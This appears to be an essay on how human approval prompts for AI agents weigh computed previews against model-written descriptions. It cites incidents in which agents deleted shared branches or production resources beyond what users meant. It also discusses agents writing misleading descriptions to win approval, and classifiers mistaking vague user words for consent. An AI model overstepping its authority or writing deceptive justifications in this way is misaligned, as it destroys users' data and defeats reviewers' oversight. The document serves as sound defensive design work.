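A contradicted claim should stop the action, because the agent is wrong about something that software could measure. If the agent had added "Orders are not affected", the harness would not have offered the reviewer an approve button. Unverifiable claims can stay in the prompt if they are labeled as such. For "Drop the unused sessions_old table", the procedure would confirm that the action drops the table. It would mark "unused" as unverifiable unless the record covered the billing system that still reads the table.

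Splitting ordinary prose into claims usually requires a language model, which may miss a claim or misunderstand it. The harness should therefore show the important effects from the record regardless of what that model concludes. A mistake could then put the wrong label on the 9,730 orders but couldn't remove them from the prompt. Alternatively, the agent could fill in a form with the affected tables, the number of rows and the environment. Software can compare those fields with the record without a model. This check would only catch errors in the fields that the form's designer included.

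## Which previews should count as evidence

Approval prompts mix facts that software computed with claims that a model wrote, and a reviewer with a few seconds to decide needs to know which of them can justify a yes. The argument for relying on computed previews goes like this:

1. Approving an action authorises its effect.
2. Text on the screen is evidence about an effect only if it would probably look different if the effect were different.
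3. A model often writes its description from the same belief that led it to choose the action, and such a description would often look the same whatever the effect.
4. A description is therefore weak evidence of an action's effect, although it may be the only statement of its purpose.

There are good objections to every step, and some of them change what a sensible rule would require.

### Authorising a goal or an effect

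If the finance department later asks who let the customer deletion remove 9,730 orders, "I only approved the cleanup" is a poor answer.

But people often authorise a goal without approving every step. Someone who hires a plumber to fix a leak doesn't approve each cut, and an agent that needed permission for every effect would save nobody any work. On this view, the employee asked for a lower fee, the description confirms that the agent is working on it, and the agent is responsible for the details.

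This kind of delegation works when both sides have the same idea of which methods are acceptable. A plumber may cut a pipe but knows not to demolish the bathroom. Agents sometimes miss such unstated limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from an internal incident log in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

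The employee already stated the goal when they assigned the task, so an approval prompt that only repeats it gives them nothing new to decide. The harness requires a second approval because someone judged that the goal alone wasn't enough permission for this kind of action.

Anthropic applies a similar rule in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions and can block them. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. A force push overwrites a branch's history on the server, and "You can force-push" isn't enough to allow one because it doesn't name the branch. If saving a change to a project would later cause an automated program to leak a secret, the user has to name the leak as well as the save.

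Goals are still useful, because a plan is a good place for a person to set limits, such as "delete accounts with no login since the start of 2024, but keep their orders". A trial run can test that limit, and here it would find 9,730 violations. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of permission prompts. Rejecting a plan may just be a way to request changes, so the difference doesn't measure how carefully people read.

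A reviewer who knows an action's effect must still decide whether anyone authorised it. Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and the classifier allowed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request), which doesn't mention a force push. A person with a perfect preview can make the same mistake, as some of Yan's participants did when they approved purchases that nobody had requested.

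### Evidence about a particular effect

A smoke alarm that sounds all day is no evidence of a fire. The same reasoning applies to approval prompts, and a likelihood ratio expresses it as a number:

L = P(prompt looks fine | harmful action) / P(prompt looks fine | harmless action)

If *L* is 1, a prompt that looks fine does not change the risk. The closer *L* is to 0, the more such a prompt lowers it.

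Computed previews can also fail this test. PostgreSQL's `DELETE 1184` leaves out the orders, so it is no better than the agent's description as evidence about them. A preview is therefore evidence only about the effects it could have shown.

A partial preview could even be worse than a description, because an exact number looks complete even when it leaves out deleted orders. A model that has read the database's rules might mention those orders, and a reviewer would be foolish to ignore that warning just because a model wrote it. But if the description doesn't mention orders, the reviewer has almost no reason to conclude that they are safe. The reviewer would have a good reason if software counted every linked table and found no other losses, because deleted orders would have changed one of the counts.

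A reviewer also cannot rely on a preview's label. *Dry-Run*, a programming tutorial, describes agents that propose an action, simulate it, ask for approval and then execute it. It advises developers to base the simulation on the real database structure or files when possible. Otherwise, a "dry run" may be only the model's prediction, which is another model-written description, even though the name sounds more reassuring.

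### Whether better models would change the argument

How far a description of a dangerous action can be trusted depends on why the agent is taking it. Anthropic distinguishes four possible reasons: the agent is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows instructions planted by an attacker, or pursues a goal of its own.

An overeager agent understands its action and misjudges only what the user would accept, so it may describe the action accurately, and the user can then read the description and refuse. An agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test copy will probably repeat the mistake in its description, as happened with Grigorev's database. In the other two cases, the agent may write the description to get the action approved. A reviewer can't tell from a reassuring description which case applies. Anthropic doesn't show the agent's prose or its tool-call descriptions to auto mode's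 classifier, partly because the classifier did worse on overeager actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool results.

The best objection is that models are improving. A future model might check the database's rules before every deletion and mention the orders without being asked. Its descriptions would then change with the deletion's effect, and older models' poor forecasts would not justify dismissing them.

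A model that recognises a harmful side effect will often choose a different action. The harmful actions that still reach a reviewer will therefore tend to be those whose harm the model missed, and its descriptions of them will omit that harm. Suppose a better model reduces the share of harmful proposals from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. Each proposal is less likely to be harmful, but the descriptions may not make it any easier for the reviewer to identify the few that still are.

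Better models would also improve computed previews, because a model that can identify that the orders table needs checking can write a preview query for the harness to run.

Model-written descriptions may not always be weak evidence. How strong they are depends on how often the model writing them leaves out harmful effects.

### The size of the difference

The following numbers are invented. An agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 200, or 2 percent, are harmful. Its description looks fine for 90 percent of the harmful actions and 98 percent of the harmless ones. A computed preview looks fine for 20 percent of the harmful actions and 90 percent of the harmless ones. The reviewer approves whatever looks fine. The remaining risk is the share of approved actions that are harmful:

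risk = hp / (hp + (1 − h)q)

Here *h* is the share of all actions that are harmful, *p* is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer approves and *q* is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer approves. With the description alone, this gives:

0.02 × 0.90 / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.98) = 1.84%

| What the reviewer uses | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Remaining risk |
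|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and approves everything | 200 | 9,800 | 2.00% |
| The description | 180 | 9,604 | 1.84% |
| The preview, always understood | 40 | 8,820 | 0.45% |
| The preview, understood half the time | 120 | 9,310 | 1.27% |

The reviewer stops 20 harmful actions with the description and 160 with the preview. But the preview also leads the reviewer to refuse 980 harmless actions instead of 196. Someone has to look at the refused actions again, or the agent has to find another way to do the work.

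Based on these figures, a better model's descriptions would have to reveal about 78 percent of harmful actions to match the preview, if they still looked fine for 98 percent of harmless ones.

#### Previews that nobody reads

The last row of the table covers the objection that a diff is no use if the reviewer doesn't read it. In this row, the reviewer understands half the previews and approves the rest without understanding them. They therefore approve 60 percent of the harmful actions: 10 percent whose previews they understand but which look fine, and 50 percent whose previews they don't understand. This raises the risk to 1.27 percent and removes much of the preview's advantage.

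People may refuse fewer than half of the dangerous actions they are asked to approve. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers added little as a second check, since they refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed.

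Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison itself. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a company's employees would. Anthropic also reports no comparison between kinds of prompt, so the study can't show how many people would have refused if they had seen the damage described in plain words. Still, a safeguard that depends on people reading every prompt closely is hard to defend.

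In the invented example, the preview has the lower risk if the reviewer understands more than about 12 percent of the previews. This assumes that the reviewer reads every description and that harmful actions are as easy to understand as harmless ones. Real previews may be less favourable, because a large change is probably harder to understand and more likely to contain something harmful.

A stricter reviewer could refuse every action whose preview they didn't understand. The risk would return to 0.45 percent, with 20 harmful actions approved, but the reviewer would also refuse 5,390 of the 9,800 harmless ones. This policy would be intolerable for routine edits but may be right for the few actions that could destroy a company's records.

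#### Warnings and reassurances

With the same numbers, a description can be useful as a warning even though it is weak as reassurance. The description looks worrying for 216 actions, 20 of which are harmful. An action with a worrying description therefore has a 9.3 percent chance of being harmful, more than four times the original 2 percent. A description that looks fine lowers the chance only to 1.84 percent.

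A harness can therefore hold an action because of the agent's description, but it should not accept a description in place of a missing preview. If the agent writes "this may affect production", the harness should hold the action even if every computed check passes. It should still look up the environment when the agent writes "this only affects staging".

### What a stated purpose can establish

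Software can compute that a command deletes a folder called `build-cache`, but usually not why the agent wants to delete it. The user's request is the best source for the overall goal. In a long task, though, the request may be an hour old and mention only a failing test, and the agent may be the only source for how that test relates to the folder.

The reasons a model gives for an action may not be why it chose that action, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve it can still judge whether the reasons are good. For example, deleting stale files from a cache folder is sensible if they could make a test fail. That reason doesn't justify deleting the whole folder if the preview shows that it also contains the only copy of a customer's data.

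An agent's stated purpose helps a reviewer only when the reviewer knows the action's effect from another source. The purpose should therefore appear beside the effect, labeled as written by the agent, along with the user's original words where possible.

### A graded standard

These arguments lead to different requirements for different parts of a prompt. They also justify asking for more when nobody can undo the action.

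| What needs support | Reversible action | Irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| The action | The literal command or arguments | The literal command with its values filled in, and a check that nothing else runs under the approval |
| Its effect | A computed preview, which may be an estimate; a description is acceptable if the harness can undo everything the action can reach | A computed preview that covers every serious kind of loss the designer can identify, from a contained trial run where possible |
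| Its uncertainty | A list of what software estimated or didn't check | The same list, with a separate check of any gap that could hide a serious loss |
| Its purpose | The user's request, with the agent's reason labelled as a claim | A request or approval that names the serious effect, with the agent's reason labelled as a claim |
| No preview is possible | Run it where the harness can undo it, then show what changed | Hold it until someone makes the action previewable or reversible, or an expert checks it independently |

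The harness also has to choose the column from computed facts, because "This can be undone" is itself a model-written description. Whether a command is reversible may change from day to day. For example, `git reset --hard` discards edits that a developer hasn't yet saved in the project's history, so the loss depends on whether there are any. Before such a command, Claude Code itself runs `git status`, which lists unsaved work, and shows the result to auto mode's classifier.

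Whatever is needed to undo an action must also survive it, and the backups at Crane's company did not. Before a harness treats a deletion as reversible, it should confirm that a backup exists somewhere the action can't reach, that the backup is recent, and that someone has successfully restored from it.

#### When software can't compute a preview

A harness shouldn't treat an unknown effect as harmless. Foreguard, an open-source preview tool for agents, classifies every action as a change unless it is clearly read-only. This default causes some unnecessary prompts, but mistaking a harmful action for a read-only one would let it run without a prompt.

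Often the agent can change an action to make a preview possible. Auto mode blocks a forced deletion such as `rm -rf "$VAR"` if the classifier can't find the variable's value in the part of the conversation it sees, because the classifier then can't tell what the command would delete. Auto mode lifts the block if the user names the exact path or if Claude repeats the command with the path written out. The new command may delete the same folder, but now a person or program can look inside it first.

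A harness could make other actions reversible. It could move files to a holding area for 30 days instead of deleting them, or schedule a bulk email for tomorrow so that someone can cancel it. For an email preview, software can list the recipients and attachments, which covers the most common serious mistakes, but it can't show how the recipients will react.

If the action's effect still can't be determined, the approval prompt should list it as unknown and go to someone who can investigate outside the agent's session, such as a database administrator who can check which programs read a table. If an ordinary reviewer has only the agent's assurance that the table is unused, their approval would go on record but add no evidence.

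#### Whether the standard is practical

Weng's prototype couldn't inspect 87 percent of ordinary commands. If every such command had to wait for an expert, the agent would be impractical. But most commands don't need unrestricted access to the computer. A sandbox that limits a command to a disposable copy of the project and blocks the network makes the command reversible, even if no software can predict what it will do. A developer could then let the agent run tests without reading descriptions of them.

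The strict column would apply mainly to actions that reach outside such an environment, including changes to production, payments and messages. Prompts for these actions should look different from routine ones and be rare enough that people still read them. Anthropic's classifier did far better than the testers, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. That advice is consistent with the classifier's results if the review is a separate task rather than one more in a long series of approvals.

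The customer deletion falls in the irreversible column. The prompt would show the computed losses and the list of unchecked places, and quote the employee's request for a lower fee, which doesn't authorise losing any orders. The employee would have to approve that loss specifically or ask for another method. Deactivating the accounts wouldn't help, since the company pays for every stored account. The agent could instead copy the customers and their orders to an archive, and the harness could test that it can restore them before asking for approval again.

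### OWASP's guidance on human trust in agents

OWASP (2025), which publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released a top ten for AI agents in December 2025. One entry, ASI09, is called "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the announcement by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, summarises the problem as "Confident, polished explanations misled human operators into approving harmful actions". This agrees with the argument that an explanation shouldn't count as evidence of an effect merely because it is convincing.

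*OWASP ASI09*, a summary of the entry by the security company PointGuard AI, describes "fake explainability", in which an agent invents a plausible reason that hides what malicious logic is doing. It also describes "consent laundering", in which opening a supposedly read-only preview has side effects, so users change something when they think they are only inspecting an action.

Because of the second risk, the standard must also require that a preview be safe to produce before anyone has approved the action. SecureFlag, a security training company whose guidance refers to OWASP's list, would prohibit previews from making network calls or changing any state. Read strictly, that rule allows trial runs only on an isolated copy. A short trial on live data may still be worth the risk for a small deletion that the database can reliably roll back, but not if the action might trigger a payment.

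According to PointGuard AI, defences against ASI09 include explicit confirmation, permanent logs, labels showing where content came from, visible risk cues and software that detects when an agent departs from its plan. These work better against an agent that an attacker has manipulated than against honest mistakes. Grigorev's agent announced that it would run `terraform destroy` and then ran it, so comparing its actions with its announced plan would not have exposed the mistake. A label reading "written by the agent" would have been accurate, but it wouldn't have shown that the state file listed the production system.

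SecureFlag also recommends more oversight when the agent's confidence is low. That is sensible as long as high confidence doesn't reduce oversight, since an agent may be entirely confident in a false belief.

OWASP's advice to developers is less specific about what a preview must contain. Y-Security's *AI Agent Security Cheat Sheet*, a copy of an OWASP document, tells them to "Implement action previews before execution" and to require explicit approval for high-impact or irreversible actions. A developer could follow the first instruction by showing either a diff or a sentence from the agent, but only the diff meets the standard above for a file edit.

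The cheat sheet's sample code assigns actions to four risk levels, from low for reading to critical for irreversible or security-sensitive actions. These levels resemble the two columns in the table, but the code assigns them by the action's name, so every call to a deletion tool would get the same level, whether it removed a temporary file or the only copy of a contract. A harness could use the name to decide whether to compute a preview, then use the preview to decide how much scrutiny the call needs.

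Schneider's *Securing Agentic AI Cheat Sheet* comes closer to the standard. It requires the exact target, the arguments and a diff before a person approves any high-impact action. A diff would work well for an edited file, but the customer deletion would also need a count of the linked orders.
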